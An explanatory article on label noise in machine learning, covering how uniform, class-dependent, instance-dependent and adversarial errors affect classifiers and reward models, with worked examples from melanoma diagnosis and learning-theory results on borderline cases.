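# Why corrupted feedback concentrated on borderline cases does outsized damage

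## What counts as a borderline case, and what counts as corrupted feedback?

Many AI systems learn from verdicts that a person, a program or another model has recorded about examples, such as that an image shows a tumour, that one answer is better than another, or that a solution passes. A verdict used in training is called a label. Researchers study how wrong labels affect a trained model under the name label noise. Much of that research is about how many labels are wrong, but it also matters which ones are. A fixed number of errors might do more harm if they fall on difficult, disputed cases than if they are spread over the whole dataset.

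Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions from microscope images. All eight agreed on 424 lesions. On 72 others, no diagnosis got more than four votes. Suppose a developer builds two training sets from all 792 lesions, each with about 16 wrong labels (2%). In the first set, the errors fall at random, so one or two land among the 72 disputed lesions. In the second, all 16 do. An auditor who only counts errors would rate the two sets as equally good.

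The disputed lesions matter a great deal to patients. The panel's most experienced pathologist broke the ties and classified 37 of the 72 lesions as invasive melanoma. Thirty-four of those were no more than a millimetre thick, the early stage at which detection improves survival most.

### How a model learns from labels

A classifier receives the features of a case, written x, and returns a label. For a skin lesion, x is the pixels of the image and perhaps the patient's age. Cases with the same features can have different labels, so the classifier has to learn the probability of each label given the features. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) lays out the standard two-class setting, in which η(x) is the probability that a case with features x has the label 1. If 1 means melanoma and η(x) = 0.9, then 90 of every 100 lesions with those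 features are melanomas.

The Bayes classifier, which is the best possible classifier, predicts "melanoma" where η(x) is above one half and "benign" where it is below. It is still wrong in 10 of every 100 cases where η(x) is 0.9, and in 45 of every 100 where η(x) is 0.55. The decision boundary is the line in feature space where the prediction changes. For the Bayes classifier, it runs through the cases where η(x) is exactly one half. A trained model's boundary approximates this ideal one from a finite number of labels. A case's margin is its distance from the boundary. If we measure it as the difference between the two labels' probabilities, the margin is 0.8 where η(x) is 0.9 and 0.1 where η(x) is 0.55.

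Labels can also be preferences. Developers of language models often show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each comparison gives a preference pair. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The boundary lies where the two scores are equal. The probability is 0.55 when A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, and 0.9 when it is 2.2 higher.

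A label can also be a plain pass or fail from a verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, uses this kind of check. A program extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key, and a second model then grades the response as well. Such a check can also supply the reward in training. It may reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative), for instance because the program could not find the answer in an unusual format.

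### Families of error

To describe label errors, theorists use a flip probability. Let ρ₊(x) be the chance that the labelling process turns a true 1 into a 0 on a case with features x, and ρ₋(x) the chance that it turns a true 0 into a 1. A label of 1 in the training data is then either a true 1 that survived or a true 0 that flipped, so the model learns from a distorted probability:

η′(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) · η(x) + ρ₋(x) · (1 − η(x))

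The families of noise differ in what the flip probability depends on. Under uniform noise, it is the same for every example. If 10% of labels are flipped this way, an η of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and an η of 0.55 becomes 0.54. Both stay on the correct side of one half, which is the basic reason learners tolerate uniform noise well.

In class-dependent noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends only on the true class. The melanoma study contains a natural example, if the panel's verdict counts as the truth. The panel reclassified 15 lesions from invasive melanoma to nevus (an ordinary mole) and 7 in the opposite direction.

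Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies from case to case, even within a class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create such cases on purpose. They lower the contrast of a dog photograph until little but the silhouette remains and "cat" becomes a plausible label, or add noise to a handwritten 4 until its open top closes and it looks like a 9.

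*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) defines "boundary-consistent" noise, a kind of instance-dependent noise in which labels flip most often where η(x) is near one half and less often further away. The paper describes this as a reasonable model of human annotation, since people make more errors on harder items. However, instance-dependent noise need not concentrate near the boundary. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) constructs some instance-dependent noise that falls mostly near class boundaries and some that falls mostly far from them.

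Finally, an adversary may choose the errors, picking both the cases and their labels. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) compare this malicious noise with their own model, in which hard cases may lie in the most damaging places but their labels are coin flips. They prove that, for a learner that minimises its number of training errors, the damage from coin flips shrinks as the dataset grows, while malicious noise can cause a constant error rate at any dataset size.

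Directed corruption pushes the labels of one kind of case towards one particular wrong answer. Suppose 10% of true melanomas are relabelled "benign" and no labels flip the other way. If η, the probability that a case is labelled melanoma, starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.81 and the best answer is still "melanoma". If η starts at 0.55, it falls to 0.495 and the best answer to the corrupted data becomes "benign". Directed corruption does not require an adversary, since a bias that many honest judges share has the same effect.

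Papers use different names for the types of label noise. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, by Frénay and Kabán, uses the terms noisy "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", which correspond roughly to uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise.

### Honest mistakes, careless labels and deliberate corruption

The equation for η′ holds whatever caused the flips, but the cause affects where the errors fall and whether they share a direction.

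*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) statistically separates several causes of honest judges' mistakes. Some items are difficult for everybody. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", for example, the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Other errors come from the individual judge, as when an annotator without medical knowledge consistently rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Others are momentary lapses, as when a tired annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is and later marks the same claim false. In Beigman and Beigman Klebanov's model, all annotators agree on easy items, but on hard items each one chooses at random, with odds that depend on his or her own bias. If that is right, honest errors are already concentrated on the hard cases before anyone corrupts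 the feedback.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes labels that people give for invalid reasons from legitimate variation, where the task is ambiguous or subjective and competent people differ. Such variation should not count as corruption. Menon and colleagues sensibly reserve the word for uncertainty beyond what the clean labels already had. Corrupted feedback is a change to the labels beyond the disagreement and error that attentive, honest judges would have produced anyway.

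Careless labelling counts as corrupted feedback, even though the worker may intend no harm to the model. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such workers click at random, which would produce uniform noise. They used two datasets that still contained known spammers, 19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other. Most spammers had answer patterns that were statistically indistinguishable from those of genuine annotators, and the minority who stood out tended to give fixed answers. A worker who always clicks "No" is wrong only where the right answer is something else, so this kind of carelessness produces class-dependent noise. The evidence is thin because only two of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues looked at were suitable.

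Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. A poisoner can place errors anywhere, including on cases where honest judges disagree so often that a false label looks like ordinary disagreement.

### Three kinds of borderline case

A borderline case is one on which honest (uncorrupted) judges split almost evenly. Let q, the honest accuracy, be the probability that an honest judge gives the right answer on a given kind of case. When a borderline case has two possible answers, q is near one half. Cases can be borderline for different reasons, and how much harm a wrong answer does depends on the reason.

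In a close-value case, the two answers are about equally good. For example, one prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators disagreed over two nonsense poems. A model that learns to prefer the slightly weaker poem loses almost nothing. Disagreements of taste are common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and they trace over three quarters of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. However, in 11% of all pairs in the first dataset and 15% in the second, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred its rival. Such answers may be close in value on average, but a model that always follows one group's preference serves the other group badly.

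A hard-to-judge case has a right answer that judges cannot reliably identify. *JudgeBench* is built from such cases. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. The correct and incorrect responses have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens, the word fragments that language models process), so length does not help a judge who cannot work out the problem. A mistake on a hard-to-judge case can do as much harm as one on an easy question. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that the harm of an annotation error depends on its severity as well as its occurrence, and a split vote does not show how severe an error would be.

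The two kinds of case are easy to confuse because both can show the same 55–45 split. If 55 of every 100 lesions with a certain appearance are malignant, a model that switches its answer from "melanoma" to "benign" makes 55 errors instead of 45. If all 100 are malignant but each honest pathologist recognises this only 55% of the time, a model that follows the majority gets all 100 right with enough labels, but all 100 wrong if corruption tips the majority. Standard classification theory treats η(x) as the probability of the true label, which implies that errors near the boundary do little harm. This is correct for the first situation but badly misleading for the second.

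Votes can also change when judges discuss a case. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists looked for abnormal cells on ten difficult slides and split 7–6 on two of them. After discussion, one of those two went from 7–6 in favour of abnormality to 3–6 against. A different slide, which had started at 10–3, also moved to 3–6. Fewer pathologists took part in the later votes, so some of the change may be due to who voted, but a clear majority still does not prove that a case was easy.

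A model-uncertain case lies near the current decision boundary of the model in training, whether or not people find it ambiguous. Only 19 of the 792 lesions in the melanoma study came from palms or soles, and a classifier trained on so few could easily assign a probability near 50% to a lesion of this type that all eight pathologists would call a mole. Cases can also be borderline for people but not for the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on preference data, the models favoured one answer about as strongly where annotators had disagreed as where they had agreed.

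Experimenters often let one kind of borderline case stand in for another. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, generate false diagnoses by drawing wrong labels from a neural network's own predictions, assuming that the network's confusions resemble a doctor's. The resemblance may be only partial. When Islam and colleagues compared the labels of a pool of classifiers with human uncertainty about the same images, the match depended on how they had degraded the images. A finding about cases where a model is uncertain therefore needs further argument before it applies to cases that are hard to judge, as does a theorem that assumes close values.

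### Overall and local rates

The overall rate, e, is the share of all labels that are corrupted. The local rate is the share corrupted within one kind of case. If all the errors fall within a share m of the cases, the local rate is e/m. For the packed set of lesions, e is 0.02 and m is 72/792, or about 0.09, so the local rate is 22%. If the disputed lesions had made up only 2% of the set, the same 16 errors would have corrupted all of their labels.

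Theoretical guarantees about noisy labels usually require that the labels retain some signal. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* states this condition as ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 for every x, which a low overall noise rate does not guarantee. Under this condition, the label stays informative about each case, not just on average.

Errors can be concentrated in one part of a dataset without that part being difficult, so a high local error rate is not in itself evidence of borderline cases. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts re-examine 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology the figure was 57%, and about a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer key. One model, Llama 3.1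 405B, ranked 16th on the original virology questions and first once the faulty ones were removed. But many of the wrong keys belonged to fairly simple questions, and Gema and colleagues suspect that a program had misread the source textbook.

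## Why does a learner average out evenly spread errors?

Under uniform noise, both flip probabilities in the earlier equation for η′ equal a single number r. If a case would honestly get a positive label with probability p, its noisy probability is therefore:

p′ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½). The noise multiplies each case's distance from an even split by 1 − 2r, which is positive as long as r is below one half. Each case therefore keeps its majority label, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels. At r = 0.5 every case becomes an even split and the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the majority labels reverse.

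Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced this kind of noise to learning theory in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the recorded verdicts of past bag searches. Some verdicts are wrong because the search missed contraband or an innocent traveller was carrying a planted package. The official has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong verdicts, which are a share r of the total. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with r + (1 − 2r)d of the verdicts. If a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 26%. With enough travellers, the official can detect this gap without knowing which verdicts were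 wrong.

Errors average out only because they are random. Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with a model in which an adversary controls some of the examples. In that model, for a wide range of learning problems, no learner can reach 5% error if the adversary controls 5% of the examples. They also proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete, even for rules that are simple lists of required features, so no known method is fast in every instance. A practical learner may therefore fail to learn the rule even though the noisy labels contain enough information.

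### The price in data

A learner needs more labels to average out heavier noise. The share of positive labels in a sample of n fluctuates by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability that a label is positive. The majority is reliable only if this fluctuation is small compared with the distance between p and one half. If noise flips each label with probability r, it multiplies that distance by 1 − 2r, so n has to grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2r)².

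When an honest judge is right 55% of the time on a borderline case (q = 0.55), the majority of 268 independent labels is correct with 95% probability, by the usual normal approximation. The table shows how the number of labels needed for that probability grows with the flip rate.

| Flip rate r | Share of labels that are right | Labels needed | Multiple of the clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 270 | 1 |
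| 0.1 | 54% | 420 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 750 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 52% | 1,700 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 51% | 6,800 | 25 |

Noise also increases the number of labels an easy case needs, but that number starts very low. If honest judges are right 90% of the time, three labels are enough for a 95% reliable majority. At r = 0.4, it takes about a hundred. The same noise adds 6,500 labels to the number needed for a borderline case.

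Angluin and Laird's learner does not need to know the error rate r in advance. It can start by guessing that at most 1/4 of the verdicts are wrong and check whether any rule fits the data that well. If none does, it raises the guess to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. The number of examples this takes grows with the same factor, 1/(1 − 2r)², apart from a logarithmic term.

### More than two classes

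With more classes, a learner can tolerate far more uniform noise, because the wrong labels are split among more classes. Suppose there are c classes, a fraction r of the labels are wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the c − 1 other classes. On a clear case, the right class keeps a share 1 − r of the labels and each wrong class gets r/(c − 1). These shares are equal when r = (c − 1)/c, which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point. For ten classes it is 90%. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the right class still has 20% of all the labels, while each wrong class has about 9%. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the tipping point is 99.9%.

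The learner loses this tolerance when all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The tipping point then falls to one half, however many classes there are, because the wrong label becomes the most common one once it covers more than half the examples. Suppose 60% of the 4s in a set of handwritten digits have wrong labels. If those labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, "4" is still six times as common as any other label. If they are all "9", the best fit to the data is to call every 4 a 9. In general, when the errors of a class are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1).

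### Noise that varies from case to case

One might expect a learner to lose its protection as soon as the flips bunch up near the boundary. Menon and colleagues proved that it does not, under two conditions. The flip rate may be any function f(x) of the case, but on each case it has to be the same for both labels, and it has to stay below one half. The derivation above then applies to each case separately:

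η′(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − ½)

The errors move the probability of a positive label closer to one half, more on some cases than on others, but never past it. The best classifier is therefore unchanged even if all the errors fall on borderline cases. Menon and colleagues also bound the damage to an imperfect learner. If its error rate on the noisy data is within ε of the best possible, its error rate on clean data is within ε/(1 − 2f_max) of the best possible, where f_max is the highest flip rate on any case. With f_max at 0.4, one percentage point of avoidable error on noisy labels means at most five on clean ones.

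Concentrating flips on borderline cases slows learning where the signal was already weakest, but does not by itself cause permanent error. Suppose that cases with q = 0.55 make up a tenth of a dataset and that 4% of all labels flip. If the flips are spread evenly, the right answer gets 54.6% of the labels on these cases, and about 320 labels per case are enough for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If all the flips land on the borderline cases, the flip rate there is 40% and the number of labels needed rises to 6,800. A developer with only 268 labels for such a case gets the right majority about 93% of the time when flips are spread evenly and about 63% of the time when they are concentrated. If the number of labels is fixed, the developer may be unable to tell an error that more data would remove from a permanent one.

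These counts treat each kind of case in isolation. A model that generalises can do better, because labels on easy cases help it to locate the boundary. Menon and colleagues trained an algorithm called the Isotron on 5,000 artificial points whose labels flipped half the time at the boundary and less often further away. It then classified 99.46% of clean test points correctly. But the Isotron assumes that the probability of a positive label only rises along some single direction, which was true of the artificial data. If the easy and hard cases do not follow such a simple pattern, labels on the easy ones help less with the hard ones.

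They also flipped labels on images of handwritten digits, again mostly near the boundary, and trained an ordinary linear model to tell 6s from 7s. The model classified 98.7% of clean test images correctly when 16% of the training labels were wrong, 94.5% when 30% were wrong, and 82.6% when 39% were wrong. The best classifier is the same at all three noise levels, so the decline comes from the limited number of images and the limits of the model.

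f(x) must stay below one half in every case, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example that fits the customs official. Travellers come in two types, and all of them are smugglers. Nine tenths are type B, and the records are wrong about 48% of them. One tenth are type A, and the records are wrong about 60% of them. Overall, 49.2% of the records are wrong, which is just under half. The correct rule, "stop everybody", disagrees with 49.2% of the records, while "stop only type B" disagrees with 47.2%. An official who chooses the rule that best fits the records will let type A through, and more data will only make the official more certain.

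The guarantee also covers only decisions made at a probability of one half. Suppose a clinic wants to biopsy every lesion with at least a 20% chance of melanoma. If a lesion has a 10% chance, but 30% of labels flip for lesions of its kind, the training data will show a 34% chance. The clinic would biopsy it unnecessarily, however many labels it collected. Menon and colleagues show that the correct cut-off in the noisy data depends on the flip rate f(x), so the clinic would need to know that rate for each kind of lesion. When missing a positive is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in medicine, even impartial noise can cause lasting mistakes.

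Noise near the boundary does less harm than noise far from it when the task is to rank cases from most to least likely. If 40% of labels flip on a case with η = 0.9 and none flip on a case with η = 0.7, the first falls to 0.58 and ranks below the second. Menon and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when flips are equally likely for either label and become less common away from the boundary.

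### Learners that fail to average

The argument so far assumes a learner that pools many labels into one answer, but some learners do not. An extreme example is a classifier that copies the label of the single most similar training example. If 20% of labels flip, it will be wrong on about 20% of clear cases, however large the dataset. A neural network with enough parameters to memorise its training set can behave similarly, because it can fit each flipped label individually, but it does not always do so. In Oyen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, a small network fitted uniform noise only beyond the tipping point.

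Very simple models can fail for a different reason. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, a method that combines simple rules into a weighted vote. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimising a convex loss, a penalty that keeps growing as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Long and Servedio built a dataset of just four points, all with the label "positive":

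- one at (1, 0), far from the boundary of the correct rule
- one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number
- two at (γ, −γ)

The rule "positive if the first coordinate is above zero" classifies all four points correctly. If a small share of labels then flip at random, the flipped copies of the far point become confident mistakes under this rule and incur a large penalty. The learner can reduce the total penalty by tilting its boundary towards the far point, which makes it less confident there. The point at (γ, 5γ) makes the boundary tilt in the direction that favours it, so the two points at (γ, −γ) end up on the wrong side and the learner gets half the dataset wrong.

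Long and Servedio proved that for any flip rate above zero and below one half, and for a broad family of convex losses, some value of γ produces this failure. Stopping the training early does not help, and neither does more data, since the proof already uses the full noisy distribution. The learner turns label errors spread uniformly over the dataset into mistakes on points close to the correct boundary.

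How far this applies to modern systems depends on what caused the failure. Many later papers attributed it to convex losses or boosting. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) showed that richer models, such as decision trees, recover the right answers on the same data with the same kinds of loss, at any noise level below one half. A linear model has to compromise between the far point and the near ones, while a richer model can fit each separately. Long and Servedio had already noted that an unrestricted model could avoid the failure by giving every point the same low confidence. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to large neural networks, though it is still a reason for caution with small models.

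Changing the loss is another possible remedy, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) gave sufficient conditions for a loss to tolerate noise when training deep networks. But noise tolerance only means that noise doesn't make the classifier worse. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) found a simple dataset on which a linear model trained with a noise-tolerant convex loss gets half the answers wrong even when every label is clean.

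### Errors that favour one label

Menon and colleagues' other condition, that both labels are flipped at the same rate, is harder to satisfy in practice. When the rates differ, a learner can still correct for the bias if every case in a class has the same chance of being flipped. In the earlier example, relabelling 10% of melanomas as "benign" lowered a lesion's η from 0.55 to 0.495, just below the 0.5 cut-off. But the correct cut-off for that data is 0.45, which still classifies the lesion as melanoma. Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, turned this idea into training methods that give the two labels different weights. On one artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

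If the bias can also differ from case to case, a learner cannot make such a correction from the noisy labels alone. Im and Grigas proved this with two hypothetical worlds that differ only on one ambiguous kind of case. In the first, about 56% of these cases are truly positive, and a tenth of the positive labels flip. In the second, about 44% are truly positive, and a tenth of the negative labels flip. In both worlds, exactly half of the recorded labels are positive. The right answer is "positive" in the first world and "negative" in the second, but the data are identical, so a learner cannot determine which world it is in, even with infinitely many labels.

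## Why do so few errors overturn the answer on a borderline case?

A learner that follows the majority needs more than half of the labels to be right. On a borderline case, barely more than half are right before any corruption, so a few errors can overturn the answer. In the two worlds that Im and Grigas constructed, relabelling a tenth of the right answers on one ambiguous kind of case made the truth permanently impossible to recover. The same corruption on an easy case would have done no lasting damage.

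Take a hard-to-judge case with two possible answers, and suppose that honest judges choose the right one with probability q. Directed corruption then turns a share s of all the labels on that kind of case from right to wrong. The right answer keeps a share q − s, and it loses its majority once

s > q − ½

At q = 0.55, that takes just over 5 in every 100 labels. At q = 0.95, it takes 45.

The threshold is slightly higher if the corruption comes from particular judges. Suppose a share a of the judges always gives the wrong answer and the rest are honest. The right answer then gets (1 − a)q of the labels, so the majority is wrong once a exceeds 1 − 1/(2q). This is higher than q − ½ because some of the corrupt judges would have been wrong anyway.

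| Honest accuracy q | Labels to flip from right to wrong | Judges who must always be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 47% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

Symmetric noise overturns a majority only at a flip rate above one half, because it also turns some wrong labels into right ones.

When the number of labels is limited, directed corruption does harm even below the 5% threshold. The majority of 268 honest labels at q = 0.55 is right 95% of the time. If an adversary flips 2.5% of the labels from right to wrong, this falls to 79%. At 5% the majority is no better than a coin toss, and at 10% it is right only 5% of the time. With more labels the decline becomes steeper and approaches a sudden drop at 5%.

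### One budget of errors, placed differently

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and collects 1,000 labels on each. On 800 clear questions, honest judges are right 95% of the time, so a typical vote is 950 to 50. The other 200 questions are hard to judge, and honest judges are right 55% of the time, so a typical vote is 550 to 450. An adversary can flip 20,000 labels from right to wrong, which is 2% of the total.

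If the adversary spreads the flips evenly, each question gets 20. The clear votes become 930 to 70 and the borderline votes 530 to 470, so all 1,000 majorities are still right.

If the adversary attacks the clear questions, each one takes 451 flips to overturn. The budget is enough for 44 of them, or 4.4% of all questions.

Overturning the answer to a borderline question takes only 51 flips, so overturning all 200 takes 10,200. The adversary can therefore corrupt a fifth of the answers with about half of its allowed flips, and use the rest to overturn 21 of the clear questions.

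Concentrating the errors on borderline cases would not have been enough by itself to overturn the answer. The table shows the share of correct labels on a borderline question when 2% of all labels are wrong.

| | Spread over all questions | All on the borderline fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 54.8% | 54% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 53% | 45% |

With so few errors, the right answer falls below one half only if the errors are both concentrated on borderline questions and directed toward the wrong answer. An evenly spread bias would also overturn the borderline questions if it flipped more than 5% of all labels from right to wrong, but that takes five times as many flipped labels as targeting those questions. Such a bias requires no knowledge of which questions are hard. If it flips between 5% and 45% of labels, the majority answer stays right on every clear question and becomes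 wrong on every borderline one.

### What does a wrong verdict cost?

So far every overturned case has counted equally, which is reasonable for hard-to-judge cases. The damage per flipped label is then 1/(q − ½), which is 20 at q = 0.55, 4 at q = 0.75 and 2.2 at q = 0.95. Flipping 1% of all labels can therefore overturn 20% of all cases if that many have q = 0.55, but only 2.2% of them if q = 0.95.

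The calculation gives a different result for close-value cases. In the earlier example, where 55 of every 100 similar lesions are malignant, the wrong verdict adds only 10 errors per 100 lesions. In general, if a fraction q of similar cases support the correct verdict, the wrong one raises the error rate by 2q − 1. This is exactly twice the q − ½ needed to overturn the verdict, whatever q is. Borderline verdicts are therefore easier to overturn, but overturning one does proportionally less harm.

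If the 1,000 questions were all of this type, the adversary would gain nothing by aiming at the borderline ones. Overturning 44 clear questions, at 0.9 errors each, adds about 40 errors per 1,000 answers. Overturning the 200 borderline questions, at 0.1 errors each, and using the remaining flips to overturn 21 clear ones adds about 39.

Overturning a verdict at q = 0.55 takes a ninth as many flips as overturning one at q = 0.95. Whether corrupting borderline cases does more damage therefore depends on how the harm from a wrong verdict changes with difficulty. It does more damage as long as a wrong verdict on a borderline case does more than a ninth as much harm as one on a clear case.

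Most real datasets presumably contain both kinds of borderline case, and an adversary may be unable to tell them apart. If one in ten borderline cases at q = 0.55 is hard to judge and the rest are close in value, the average damage per flip is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8. That is more than the 2.2 for clear cases but far less than the 20 for cases that are hard to judge. If half of the borderline cases are hard to judge, the average is 11.

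### Errors that more data does not remove

Im and Grigas turned their two worlds into a general lower bound. Let ρ be a ceiling on ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x), the sum of the two flip probabilities, for every kind of case. They proved that any learner, given any number of noisy labels, will in some situation have an expected error at least ρ/16 above the best possible. They also proved that a learner that fits the noisy labels does at most 3ρ worse than one that fits clean labels, apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow. The unavoidable error is therefore proportional to the noise level. The paper's abstract calls ρ the average noise rate, but the proofs use it as a ceiling for every kind of case.

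The proof sets the corruption exactly at the threshold derived above, so a learner can only guess on the ambiguous cases. These make up three quarters of the data, and the rest are perfectly clear. In the earlier example, where the honest labels split 55.6% to 44.4%, ρ is 0.2.

The bound is small because Im and Grigas count the cost as for close-value cases. A wrong guess on the ambiguous kind costs 11 extra errors per 100, so guessing raises the overall error by about 4 percentage points. Suppose instead that these cases have a right answer, which honest judges recognise 55.6% of the time. The flips and the data stay the same, but guessing now gives the wrong answer on 37.5% of all cases. (The theorem itself would then treat honest mistakes as noise, so its ρ would be much larger than 0.2.)

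In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) replace the noise rate with relative signal strength, a measure of how much information the labels still carry about a case. With two classes, it is the noisy probability's distance from one half divided by the clean probability's distance from one half, or zero if the majority has flipped. On a hard-to-judge question with q = 0.55, the clean probability of the right answer is 1, so honest labels have a strength of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Directed flips of 2%, spread evenly across questions, lower this to 0.06. If the adversary concentrates the flips on the borderline questions, the strength there falls to zero.

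Zhu and colleagues proved that the error that remains with unlimited data depends on the share of cases with little or no signal. If this share is ε and there are two classes, no learner can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, and a learner that ignores the noise stays within ε. If a fifth of cases have no signal, the unavoidable error is 10 to 20 percentage points in the worst case, even if flipping only 1% of all labels caused it.

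A very high overall error rate can also be nearly harmless. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes labeled by human annotators, 40% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to these labels, using features from a network that had learned without labels, and it was right on 95.7% of test images. They estimated that at most 4% of the images had no signal. This estimate is rough because it compares the predictions of two trained classifiers, but it fits the theory, since annotators who make different mistakes on the same image rarely outvote the right answer.

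### How much depends on choosing the cases?

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary who, with probability η, replaces each training example with any case and any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more, however much data and computing power it has. To be sure of 90% accuracy, a learner therefore needs a corruption rate below about 9%.

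*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) includes a short proof that shows the mechanism. Suppose that 90% of cases are common and 10% are rare, and that two candidate rules disagree only on the rare ones. An adversary controls 10 of the 110 training examples. The other 100 are correctly labeled and include about 10 rare cases. The adversary makes all 10 of its examples rare cases with the wrong label. The rare cases now have about ten correct labels and ten wrong ones, so the learner cannot tell which rule is right.

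The rare case in this proof is vulnerable because it has so few honest labels. The adversary's labels make up 9% of the whole dataset but 50% of the labels on the rare case. The case is not borderline, since every honest label on it is right.

An adversary can do even more damage to a learner that sees only positive examples. Kearns and Li considered rules that list required features, such as "must have a signature". To hide a requirement, the adversary adds examples that violate it but are labeled positive, at the same low frequency as genuine examples that lack some optional feature. With 11 features, the learner can keep its error to 10% only if fewer than 1% of the examples are corrupted.

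Diochnos contrasts this with an adversary who can change only the labels, not the cases, and only on examples picked at random. If uncorrupted labels are always right, overcoming this adversary takes no more data than overcoming uniform noise. A learner can tolerate any corruption rate below one half. The adversary's power in Kearns and Li's model therefore comes from concentrating the corruption.

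This reassuring result depends on the honest labels being right. On a hard case, where honest judges are right only 55% of the time, the same adversary can overturn the answer by making a random 9% of the labels wrong, without needing to choose which ones.

An adversary who can choose which labels to flip can raise the learner's error to at most about twice the share of wrong labels. If every kind of case has many labels, the learner gets a case wrong only when at least half of its labels are wrong, so 15% wrong labels can make it wrong on at most 30% of the cases. In the example with 1,000 questions, honest mistakes make 13% of the labels wrong, and the adversary raises the total to 15%. The learner's error rises from zero to 22%, which is within the bound. It rises this much because the honest mistakes had already brought the borderline questions close to a tie.

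*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a learner can halve this worst case by randomizing its answers. When corruption affects only labels, the optimal error falls from twice the noise rate to the noise rate. A learner that answers in proportion to the labels illustrates why. If 45% of the labels on a question are right, it gives the right answer 45% of the time, so its overall error equals the share of wrong labels, wherever the adversary puts them. After the attack on the 1,000 questions, its error would be 15%, compared with 22% for the majority vote. Without an attack, its error would be 13% and the majority vote's would be zero, because the proportional learner doesn't average out honest mistakes.

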